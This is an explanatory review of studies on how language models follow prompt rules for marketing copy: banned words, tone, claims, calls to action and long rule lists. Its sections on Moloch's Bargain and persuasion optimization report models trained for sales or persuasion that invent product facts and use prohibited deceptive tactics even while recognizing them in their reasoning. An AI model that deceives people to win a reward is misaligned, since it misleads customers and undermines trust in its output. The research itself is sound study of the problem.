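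Rana's violation rates probably overstate what a shop would see. The experiment used one small model, put the prohibition in the user's message, and required one-word answers, so the model could not answer correctly when the forbidden word was the only right answer. An advertisement can use another word, such as "affordable", or describe another feature, such as the battery. The link between pressure and failure is more likely to carry over to commercial writing than the 44% figure.

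### The Taboo study

A model has more ways to avoid a word in a longer answer. In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words printed on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play the game with 194 Italian cards. The prompt listed the forbidden words, banned any word that shared a root with them, and limited the description to 30 words, about the length of a short advertisement.

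The researchers tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they ran with and without reasoning. They counted exact violations, where a forbidden word itself appeared, separately from morphological violations, where only a related form appeared, such as "cheaper" for "cheap".

| Share of descriptions | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
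|---|---|---|---|
| Exact violation, no prohibition in the prompt | 52.1% | 55.2% | 45.9% |
| Exact violation, with prohibition | 2.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Only a morphological violation, with prohibition | 4.6% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| Fully valid, with prohibition | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |

A fully valid description also had to be complete and not give away the target word. Without the prohibition, the models would have used the forbidden words in about half of their descriptions, and the prohibition prevented most of these uses in all three cases. Gemma, the smaller model, followed the rule much better than gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, so size alone is a poor guide to how well a model will comply.

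The share of valid descriptions rose from 72.2% to 97.4% with reasoning, which lets a model check a draft against the list. However, the researchers applied a repetition penalty only when reasoning was on, and this may account for part of the gain. The penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and the forbidden words appear in the prompt. According to the text of the paper, all the remaining violations with reasoning were related forms, but its detailed results list exact violations in 1.0% of descriptions (two cards).

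Human players showed a similar pattern. When they described a card without preparation, 82.1% of 39 descriptions avoided both the forbidden words and their related forms. When they had time to think, 97.5% of 40 descriptions did. Nearly all the violations were related forms, which a shop should either ban explicitly or decide to accept.

### Blocking words during generation

Token blocking applies constrained decoding to banned words. In its simplest form, the software blocks a fixed set of tokens at every step.

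Banning a word by blocking tokens is difficult because words and tokens do not match up. A common word may have several tokens, such as "cheap", "Cheap" and "cheap" with a space before it, and the software has to block them all. A rarer word may consist of several tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Blocking the first token also removes "cat" and every other word that starts with that token.

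Candussio and colleagues had the same problem when they blocked every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word's stem. One card banned the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". Because "per" and "la" also mean "for" and "the", the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles. The average card blocked 469 of the model's roughly 262,000 tokens.

Their second method waits until the model has finished a word and compares its stem with the list. If they match, the software goes back to the start of the word, blocks the token that began it at that position, and lets the model continue from there. Paech and colleagues use a similar method for whole phrases, with an adjustable strength *s* between 0 and 1:

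new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

At a strength of 0.2, the software makes the first token of a banned phrase a hundred times less likely. At full strength, it blocks the phrase. A weaker setting still allows a banned word when the text clearly needs it, such as "tapestry" when a user asks for an essay about tapestries.

Paech and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 overused words and phrases. Going back and rewriting removed every listed phrase without lowering the quality of the writing, as scored by a model judge, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. Simple token blocking made the text repetitive and incoherent, and its quality score fell to 28 out of 100 with the longest list. A shop with ten banned words would see far less slowdown from rewriting or damage to the text from blocking.

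In the Taboo study, both ways of blocking words eliminated exact violations for Gemma and for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. But only about 82% of the descriptions from gpt-oss-20b without reasoning were fully valid, because 17.5% revealed the target word, compared with 3.1% with the prompt alone. The target word, which the prompt had never banned, was apparently among the most likely words left once the most obvious related words were blocked. Blocking "cheap" could similarly make "bargain" or an actual price more likely.

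Human readers guessed the target more often from descriptions written with blocking (38%) than from those written under the prompt's prohibition (23%), although the test involved only eight people and 80 cards. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the model overcautious and its descriptions short on detail, while blocking forces it to paraphrase more precisely.

Token blocking can't stop a model from misspelling a banned word or using a closely related word that isn't on the list. Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark in which models got around bans in both ways. For a handful of words, it is simpler to search the finished text and ask for a new version. This works with any provider, but it misses the same misspellings and related words.

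### Banned strings and banned ideas

The rule "Never use the word 'cheap'" bans a particular sequence of letters, but Fernhill Audio presumably wants to avoid the idea that its headphones are low-priced or discounted. The word and the idea appear together less often than one might expect.

| Headline | Search for the word "cheap" | Search for words starting with "cheap" | Suggests a low price? |
|---|---|---|---|
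| Cheap headphones for travel | Found | Found | Yes |
| Cheaper than you think | Missed | Found | Yes |
| Ch3ap and cheerful sound | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| Big sound on a student budget | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| No cheap plastic, just oak | Found | Found | No |

A wider search catches the second headline but misses the third and fourth, and it still rejects the last one, even though that headline suggests a high price. Adding "budget", "bargain" and "save" to the list would catch more violations but also reject "save your playlist", so checking the rule still requires a reader or a model judge.

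*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models avoid a subject that the system prompt bans. The subjects came in pairs of rivals, such as Nike and Adidas, so the test is close to the rule "never name a competitor". The conversations were designed to lead toward the banned subject, and in some the user asked about it directly. GPT-4 judged whether the reply mentioned the subject, even indirectly.

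GPT-4, Llama 2 13B Chat and OpenHermes 7B each brought up the subject in 33% of replies when the prompt did not prohibit it. A prohibition lowered the rate to 13% for GPT-4 and 25% for Llama 2 13B Chat, but OpenHermes 7B's rate rose to 36%. After the researchers trained OpenHermes 7B on examples of replies with the subject edited out, the same kind of prohibition brought its rate down to 17%. Developers can therefore train a model to leave out a subject named in the prompt. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

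More recent models are very good at leaving out a banned word, but the idea behind it can still shape the text. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but one model with the secret "violin" wrote about an elegant stringed instrument and its bow.

A second model then read two stories with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so guessing would be right half the time. For five of the seven writing models, this reader was right in 64% to 79% of cases. Without any instruction to keep the word secret, the reader was right in 97% to 100% of cases for four of the five models in the main analysis. The instruction therefore usually helped, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was 78% with or without it. The secret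 word was easier to detect when it was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt, which slightly favors putting prohibitions in the system prompt.

A stronger instruction to avoid all associated themes and imagery made most models overshoot toward the opposite. With the secret word "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man throwing plates and speeding down a highway. A shop that forbids every hint of a discount might similarly get copy about luxury, which could be just as unwelcome.

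Short jokes of about 12 words did not reveal the secret, but the models mostly told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was, so this result may not apply to headlines. A headline has to be about the product, and if the product details mention a sale, the model has a specific reason to mention it.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) reports a much weaker effect on plain descriptions. When a concept was banned, Llama 3.1 8B's text was closer in meaning to it than text written without any mention of it, but only by 0.012 on the similarity score. The researchers also report that the prohibition eliminated literal mentions, but their method excluded outputs that named the banned concept, so the reported zero does not measure how often the prohibition failed.

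While the model avoided the word, information about the concept also remained detectable in its internal state. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to keep track of a concept to avoid it, though they did not establish that this information causes the drift in meaning.

### Saying what to write instead

Common advice is to replace prohibitions with positive instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's current guide for its Claude models, says under formatting, "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". For example, it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of banning Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists. The guide offers no test results for this advice, and a sample prompt a few lines later uses both "DO NOT" and "NEVER".

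Elsewhere the guide calls "NEVER use ellipses" less effective than a prohibition which explains that a speech program will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. Fernhill Audio could likewise explain that "cheap" makes customers doubt the quality of the headphones. Anthropic says Claude can generalize from such an explanation, which might help it avoid "bargain" and other words the shop forgot to list.

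The best controlled evidence on wording comes from Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave models the same 100 short tasks with the same length rule in different words, and a program checked whether each answer had exactly the required number of words. These are the averages for eleven models, with N standing for the number:

| Wording | Answers of the right length |
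|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Three of the five negative wordings did clearly worse than the positive one, but the other two did about as well. The three best wordings all contain the phrase "exactly N words", so stating the target plainly may matter more than avoiding "not". A further test with nine models also suggests this. The short positive wording scored 54.9%, but a positive sentence with the number at the end scored only 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst negative wording in the table.

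The effect also varied by rule and by model. When the rule was to use a keyword exactly once, average compliance across six models fell from 77.4% with positive wording to 55.3% with "do not" wording and 44.3% with "avoid" wording. Switching from positive to "avoid" wording lowered GPT-4o mini's compliance from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 88.0% to 91.0%. For a rule requiring JSON, "avoid" wording had the highest average compliance.

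Most of the additional keyword failures were answers that left the keyword out. Negative wording near a word apparently made weaker models less likely to use it, which is a fault when the word is required but what a shop wants when the word is banned. These experiments therefore can't settle how to word a prohibition. Zhan and colleagues tested requirements, each of which can be stated positively without changing its meaning. A prohibition such as "Never use the word 'cheap'" has no exact positive equivalent, because an instruction to write about sound quality still permits the word.

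Prohibitions are not always weaker than requirements. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts whose rules could not all be followed at once. When a prohibition conflicted with a requirement, the models followed the prohibition.

Some evidence does favor giving the model something else to write about. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), instructions to "use X" appeared easier to follow than instructions to "not use Y". Models followed rules over 99% of the time when the rules matched the way they usually code, and did markedly worse when the rules went against it, much as Rana found with semantic pressure. The study did not directly test rewriting a prohibition as positive steps.

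Holtzman and West came closer to such a test by keeping the prohibition and telling the model to focus on a different word. With Llama 4, the reader could no longer detect the real secret (51%, about chance) but detected the substitute 71% of the time. The substitute also partly displaced the secret for the other models, except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

For Fernhill Audio, the equivalent prompt would be "Write about sound, comfort and battery life. Never use the word 'cheap'." The first sentence gives the model other things to write about, which may make it less likely to use the banned word, and the second still forbids the word if it would otherwise come up. The shop can test whether the first sentence helps by generating a few hundred advertisements with it and a few hundred without it, searching them for "cheap" and having someone read a sample for hints of a discount.

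## Experiments on marketing copy: claims, tone and calls to action

Experiments on tone and claims rely mainly on model judges, so their results depend heavily on what a judge accepts.

### MOSAIC: 21 rules for business texts

The published test closest to a shop's own prompt is MOSAIC, a benchmark by Purpura and colleagues at the American bank Capital One. Its system prompts asked for a marketing email, a product review, an FAQ entry or an internal memo, and listed 1 to 20 rules. The user's message described one of eight products, such as wireless earbuds or a savings account. The researchers generated 765,472 prompts and sampled 4,000. The sampled prompts had 10.5 rules on average, and each rule appeared in about 2,000 prompts.

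They tested seven models in November 2025, five open and two commercial. Two of the open models, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, were compressed, which may have lowered their scores. The commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best available. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rate for each rule.

| Rule | Checked by | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
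| Put the body into lists with dashes | Code | 7.0% (DeepSeek-R1) | 98.6% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Reach a set readability score | Code | 41.7% (DeepSeek-R1) | 80.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Write two or three paragraphs | Code | 57.2% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 99.3% (Qwen3) |
| Keep paragraphs to 2–4 sentences | Code | 62.1% (Qwen3) | 90.6% (Mixtral 8x7B) |
| No superlatives without a source | Judge | 66.0% (DeepSeek-R1) | 78.6% (Qwen3) |
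| Avoid given keywords | Code | 74.8% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 99.9% (Gemini) |
| Support every significant claim | Judge | 77.7% (Gemini) | 93.3% (Claude) |
| Include the first-name placeholder | Code | 83.9% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 100% (Gemini) |
| End with a set marker | Code | 84.9% (DeepSeek-R1) | >99.9% (Claude) |
| Vary sentence length | Code | 87.2% (Gemini) | 99.7% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Use given keywords | Code | 88.3% (DeepSeek-R1) | 99.2% (Gemini) |
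| Begin with a set marker | Code | 90.0% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 100% (three models) |
| Report features correctly | Judge | 92.6% (Mixtral 8x7B) | >99.9% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Reply in JSON | Code | 97.2% (DeepSeek-R1) | 100% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Put the main point first | Judge | 97.7% (DeepSeek-R1) | 99.9% (Qwen3) |
| Have a clear purpose | Judge | 99.0% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 100% (two models) |
| Use unambiguous language | Judge | 99.1% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 100% (three models) |
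| Keep the given tone | Judge | 99.2% (Claude) | >99.9% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Avoid contradictions | Judge | 99.2% (Claude) | 100% (five models) |
| Use positive language | Judge | 99.6% (Claude) | 100% (three models) |
| Keep sentences to 25 words | Code | 99.6% (DeepSeek-R1) | >99.9% (two models) |

No model was best on every rule. The small Llama 3.1 8B put its text into dash lists 96.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for Claude, but it left out banned keywords only 82.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% for Claude. A business that depends on one rule would learn little from an average over all 21 rules.

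### What counts as a pass

The standard behind several of these rates is looser than it looks, because half marks counted as a pass. For banned keywords, the mark was the share of the listed words that the text left out. If the prompt banned "comfort" and "battery", an email about earbuds could use one of them and still pass. An email could also pass the sentence-length rule with half its sentences over 25 words. Broken JSON also got partial marks, with more for smaller errors, so a reply that a shop's software could not read may have counted as a pass.

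The banned keywords, however, were hard to avoid, because each product's required and banned words came from the same five terms. A prompt could forbid "camera" in an email about a smartphone with a "triple-lens camera system". In Rana's terms, the semantic pressure was high. Gemini and Claude still did well, even allowing for the half marks.

The 7% for dash lists may be partly due to the checking program, which looked for a dash at the start of every line. An email with a subject line, a greeting, three dashed points and two lines of sign-off fails because only three of its seven lines start with a dash. A list with asterisks fails on every line. The Llama models' results show that the check can be passed, but a shop that gets a result like this should read some of the failed texts before it changes models.

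For every model, over 99% of texts passed the tone check, but the standard was low. The prompt named one of four tones: "empathetic and apologetic", "formal and authoritative", "enthusiastic and inspiring" or "neutral and objective". GPT-4o-mini then rated from 0 to 10 how far it agreed that the text kept that tone throughout. A text could pass with a 5, which meant that the judge neither agreed nor disagreed.

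The comparison with human experts also gives some reason for doubt. The judge failed only about 5% of texts, averaged over its nine rules. If the agreement scores of 0.82 and 0.83 are plain percentages, it disagreed with each expert on 17% or 18% of the sample. If the sample was typical, the texts the judge failed account for at most about 5 percentage points of that disagreement, so in more than one case in ten the judge passed a text that the expert failed. The researchers give no separate figure for tone, and 250 texts spread over nine rules leave only about 28 for each.

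Scores for some unrelated qualities were closely correlated, which is another warning sign. In Gemini's texts, the correlation between freedom from contradictions and positive language was 0.92. This could be because a few broken replies failed every check, or because the judge scored on general impression.

The near-perfect scores therefore show that models seldom write in a tone that a lenient judge finds plainly wrong, but they are weak evidence that a calm advertisement stays calm to the end. A useful control would be to ask the judge whether deliberately enthusiastic emails are "neutral and objective". If most passed, the original scores would mean very little.

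### Superlatives and unsupported claims

No model followed the rule on superlatives in more than 79% of texts, the lowest top score for any of the 21 rules. The product descriptions were one sentence long and contained no sources, so a model could comply honestly only by leaving superlatives out. Under the judge's instructions, a text without superlatives could pass.

Purpura and colleagues suggest that the rule requires a kind of self-criticism about evidence that models have not yet developed. Habit is another possible cause, because marketing copy is full of superlatives and a model is likely to use them. An outright ban on "best", "greatest" and a few similar words would remove the need to weigh evidence, and a program could check for violations.

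Models supported their claims more often, in 78% to 93% of texts. In the prompt's example, "It's faster" becomes "It's faster because it uses a next-generation processor". The rule requires only that the text give a reason, so a false reason would satisfy it. For Fernhill Audio's headphones, "comfortable all day, thanks to memory foam" follows the rule even though the product details don't mention memory foam.

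A separate rule on correct features should catch the memory foam. In five of the seven models, texts that met the rule on correct features also tended to meet the rule on supporting claims, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.44. Asking for reasons therefore doesn't seem to have led models to invent them, although the same judge scored both rules. A shop should still use the two rules together and give the model enough product facts to draw on.

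### Keywords against readability, and the order of the rules

Some rules make others harder to keep. One MOSAIC rule asks for a Flesch Reading Ease score, a common measure of how easy a text is to read, between 70 and 80. The standard formula is:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

With 15-word sentences, a text must average 1.32 to 1.44 syllables per word to score in this range. Long keywords make that difficult. In a 100-word text, replacing a one-syllable word with "innovation", one of the smartphone keywords, adds three syllables and lowers the score by about 2.5 points. Four such replacements lower it by about 10 points, the full width of the range.

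In all five open models, texts that used the required keywords were less likely to reach the readability target, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.34. Claude and Gemini showed no correlation stronger than 0.2, but Claude missed the target in 40% of texts and Gemini in 46%. A shop that needs phrases such as "noise cancellation" could set a lower readability target or ask only for short sentences, which the models managed easily.

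The order of the rules also mattered. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of the list more often, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with rules near the end. Compliance for Claude and Gemini peaked sharply at position 19 and dropped sharply at position 20.

These position effects are less certain than they look in Purpura and colleagues' charts. Results for the first rule include prompts of every length, while results for the twentieth come only from prompts with 20 rules, and nearly all models did worse with more than 15 rules. Part of the apparent advantage of early rules may therefore come from shorter lists. Only about 200 prompts had 20 rules, and the sampling balanced the mix of rules at each position only approximately. Moving the most important rule to the top is not a safe general recommendation, though a shop can easily try it with its own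 model.

### Moloch's Bargain: training a model to sell

MOSAIC tested models as their developers had released them. A company may also train a model to sell better, and the reward for selling then competes with any rule on truthful claims. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The researchers prompted the model to write a one-paragraph sales pitch that encourages customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". The model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 customers with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each customer chose between the pitches. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

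El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 other products. GPT-4o judged whether each pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. The wording of this criterion came from American consumer law.

| Model and training | Choices won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
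| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. Llama's gain of 6.3 points came with a 5.7% rise in flagged pitches, while the 14.0% rise came with a gain of 5.9 points. The "increase in sales" is the share of simulated choices above an even split, and no real purchases were involved. The abstract on the site of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, also pairs these figures.

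The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. Three runs of the judge on the untrained Llama's pitches gave 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54%, a wider spread than the rise. Qwen's increase was clearer, because every run after training on winning pitches gave a higher rate than every run before it. But Qwen hardly sold any better, so this is poor evidence that increasing sales required more deception.

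A repeat produced a stronger result with a different audience of simulated customers, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in the city or the country. Llama trained with comments won 57.1% of choices, and the share of flagged pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with no overlap between the runs before and after training. Flagged pitches rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size.

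The untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case, for example, did not mention the material. After training on winning pitches, the model wrote of "high-quality materials", and after training with comments it described "soft and flexible silicone", a material that was not in the product description. El and Zou compared the judge with human labels on 20 sales pitches and found that they agreed on 18, but 20 pitches are too few to confirm a failure rate of 2% or 3%.

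The experiment provides less evidence about the truthfulness instruction than its abstract suggests. El and Zou write that misaligned behavior emerged even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful, and they see this as a sign that current safeguards are fragile. But every sales prompt contained the instruction, before and after training, so the experiment can't show how much deception it prevented. The judge still passed at least 96% of pitches after training, though for a shop with thousands of products, even 2% could mean dozens of misleading advertisements.

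Published criticism of the paper seems sparse. A reader commenting on *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objected to the "spurious precision" of the percentages. The spread between the judge's runs supports that complaint.

El and Zou acknowledge that simulated customers may not behave like real ones. In response, they surveyed 38 people about 49 products. People preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value implies. The survey measured only which pitch people preferred, so it cannot confirm the rise in deception.

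### A stronger reward for persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3 models as prosecutors in simulated trials based on records from London's Old Bailey court. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the argument moved a simulated juror toward conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge could identify invented facts more easily than in an open-ended sales pitch.

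When facing a skeptical juror, a model invented about one fact per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The behavior carried over to a game in which the model persuaded a buyer to view a house. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar result for bargaining, where training for profit alone made models more deceptive.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could prevent this. One version of the prompt defined 31 acceptable tactics and 11 prohibited ones. Before training, it reduced the number of prohibited tactics per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger, but most of this benefit disappeared as training continued. The models could identify the prohibited tactics in their written reasoning but still used them in their arguments.

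Subtracting points for each prohibited tactic worked better and cut the number of these tactics by more than half. It also made the models less persuasive. The juror's shift grew by about a quarter, compared with more than three quarters when only persuasion counted. The same model deducted the points and did the final count, so some of the improvement may come from tactics it failed to detect.

Training the models to recognize invented facts made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many prohibited tactics per game as models trained only to persuade. A rule to check claims may therefore have little effect if training has rewarded the model for making them up.

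Fernhill Audio would face this risk if it, or a company that sells it a writing tool, trained a model on clicks or sales, but not if it only sent its prompt to an ordinary commercial model. A milder version might appear if the shop kept adding its best-selling advertisements to the prompt, because any exaggeration that sold well would become an example for the model to follow. Checking the advertisements against the product details would reduce that risk.

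### Calls to action

Published tests of call-to-action rules are hard to find. Controlled measurements would be useful for rules a shop might set, such as requiring exactly one call to action, forbidding false urgency, or forbidding calls to action altogether. MOSAIC has no call-to-action rules. Amazon's advertising prompt, in *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, deals with calls to action, but it was written for a working system rather than a controlled test.

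Related benchmarks do not directly address this question. *DarkBench* (2025), which tests chatbots for manipulative behavior, leaves out fake urgency and fake scarcity on the grounds that models seldom produce them in conversation. That reasoning does not apply to advertisements, where "while stock lasts" is a common phrase. *Evalet* (2025) includes the persuasiveness of calls to action among its criteria for advertisements, so a judge using it might give high marks to the sentence that Fernhill Audio's eighth rule forbids.

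The nearest measurement comes from live sales chats. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared Javo, a model that Tannenbaum's company had trained on sales conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as sales agents on 100 websites between May and September 2026. On each site, both agents received the same prompt. Human auditors read 2,000 conversations from each agent and found false scarcity, false urgency or invented popularity in 0.01% of Javo's turns and 0.05% of GPT-5.2's.

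Both rates are very low, but they don't show that a prompt rule works, because an output filter was also in place and no group of visitors saw an agent without the rules. The printed prompt limits the agent to facts found in the shop's data and contains nothing about urgency, although Tannenbaum writes that both agents had instructions against urgency. The auditors' definition also covers only false urgency, so "Only two left" would be acceptable if true, whereas Fernhill Audio forbids any pressure to hurry.

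The difference between the agents is too small to interpret. Conversations typically had six to eight messages, about half from the agent, so the two rates correspond to roughly one turn and three turns. The difference in unsupported claims, 0.15% of turns against 0.56%, is based on more cases. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports no independent statistical review.

Other instructions in the prompt can work against a ban on pressure. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had four models write code for 1,080 parts of online shops, such as deal banners and membership forms. Designers then looked for features that mislead or pressure customers, and found deal banners among the worst. The share of parts with at least one such feature was 15.8 percentage points higher when the system prompt included business goals such as "Maximize sales and revenue".

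In a smaller follow-up with 216 parts, a system prompt built around human values reduced these features more than an explicit instruction to avoid them did. Many of the features were visual, such as misleading colors, so the figures do not apply to written advertisements. They do suggest leaving "maximize sales" out of a prompt that also forbids pressure, as a precaution.

### Brand voice

Tests of brand voice are as scarce as tests of calls to action. MOSAIC's four tones are general styles that any company might use. Tannenbaum's prompt had a field for each site's brand tone, but the auditors did not score it. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) tests marketing ideas. Its system prompt calls for "strategic, surprising, and never cliché" thinking in a single plain sentence and does not mention a particular brand's voice.

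A shop with enough older copy can test whether a model matches its style. It could pair the model's advertisements with its own past ones for similar products, then ask people who know the brand to pick out the model's text in each pair. If they are right about half the time, they cannot tell the two apart. If they are right much more often, the shop can turn the features they point to, such as longer sentences or more adjectives, into narrower rules that are easier to check than "sound like us".

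## Experiments on many rules at once

If each rule in a prompt holds 98% of the time and failures are independent, ten rules all hold in 82% of responses, and forty rules all hold in 45%.

This calculation also assumes that a rule holds as often among forty others as it does alone. In experiments, failures are roughly independent when the rules are compatible, but each rule holds less often as more rules are added. Long lists therefore hold less reliably than the calculation predicts.

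### From 10 to 160 rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Every prompt included the same five rules: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each remaining rule required or banned one word, and a program checked every rule. Eliav presented the rules in four formats, placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message, and collected 20 essays for each combination. Each observed rate in the table therefore covers 160 essays.

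| Model | All rules kept, 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 40 rules, predicted from the 10-rule rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 12% |

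At 120 and 160 rules, no model wrote an essay that kept them all.

Claude Sonnet 5 followed all 10 rules 93.8% of the time. If rules failed independently and at the same average rate, it would follow all 20 rules 88% of the time (0.938²) and all 40 rules 77% of the time (0.938⁴). The observed rates were 75.0% and 23.8%. Assuming independence, the average failure rate per rule rose from 0.6% at 10 rules to 1.4% at 20 and 3.5% at 40. For rules of equal difficulty, the increase was probably larger, because the added rules were all simple word rules, while half of the first ten were the harder fixed ones. Only Qwen 27B's rate of following every rule fell about as fast as this calculation predicts.

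Some of the fall may come from the task itself, because every required word has to fit into an essay of limited length, and each new rule leaves fewer texts that satisfy the list. Eliav's design can't separate this effect from a model losing track of its rules. A looser length limit would help only if space is the problem.

### Format and placement

Eliav wrote the same rules in Markdown, plain text, flowing prose and a table. No format was best for every model. The per-rule pass rates for Markdown and plain text usually differed by about two percentage points or less, although Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text at 160 rules.

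The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose pass rate was 18.1 points lower with prose than with plain text at 40 rules, and 15.0 points lower with a table than with plain text at 80 rules. The other four models stayed within about 2.5 points across these formats. The affected Gemini replies often contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's private check of the rules, with no essay. A shop that publishes without review could have sent that fragment to its customers.

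Placement had about as large an effect, but the direction varied by model. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-rule pass rate by 6.6 points and Qwen 35B's by 5.1. It lowered Gemini's by 8.7 points and Qwen 27B's by 1.8, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

Eliav recommends testing both placements. With 160 rules, however, every essay broke at least one, so these figures are a weak guide for a prompt with eight rules. Rules in the system prompt also take precedence over conflicting text in the user's message, such as a supplier's product description that calls the headphones "the cheapest on the market".

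### Rules tested alone and together

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured how much a rule suffers from having others beside it. They chose 15 rules based on IFEval, worked out which ones clash, and attached one to ten compatible rules to each of the same 216 writing tasks. A program checked every response. Given a single rule at a time, GPT-4o passed at these rates:

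| Rule given alone | Passed |
|---|---|
| Include a title; use quotation marks; no commas | 100% |
| Required keywords | 98% |
| All capitals; all lowercase | 97% |
| Set number of uses of a keyword | 96% |
| Forbidden keywords; placeholders | 95% |
| Number of bullet points | 88% |
| Number of paragraphs; number of capitalized words | 87% |
| Character count | 81% |
| Number of sentences | 73% |
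| Count of one particular character | 62% |

Counting was again the weak point, as in the experiments on length. On average, GPT-4o kept a single rule 94% of the time, which predicts 54% for ten independent rules. It kept all ten in only 21% of responses. But when the prompt contained ten rules, each of them held 85% of the time on average, and 0.85¹⁰ is 20%, very close to the observed rate. The same calculation works fairly well for other models:

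| Model | One rule alone | Each rule among ten | All ten, predicted from rules alone | All ten, predicted from rules among ten | All ten, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 92% | 66% | 43% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |

Harada and colleagues refined this prediction by using each rule's own rate instead of an average. Across six models, predictions from rules tested alone missed the observed ten-rule rate by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 2 points for predictions from rules tested together. A shop should therefore test each rule inside the full prompt, because testing it alone will make it look too reliable.

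Compliance with a single rule can also fall much further than the average. In a parallel test on program code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines to 79 characters in 97% of cases when this was the only rule, but in only 2% when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate dropped from 99% to 20%. One of the other rules required a license notice, whose long sentences may have caused some of the overlong lines.

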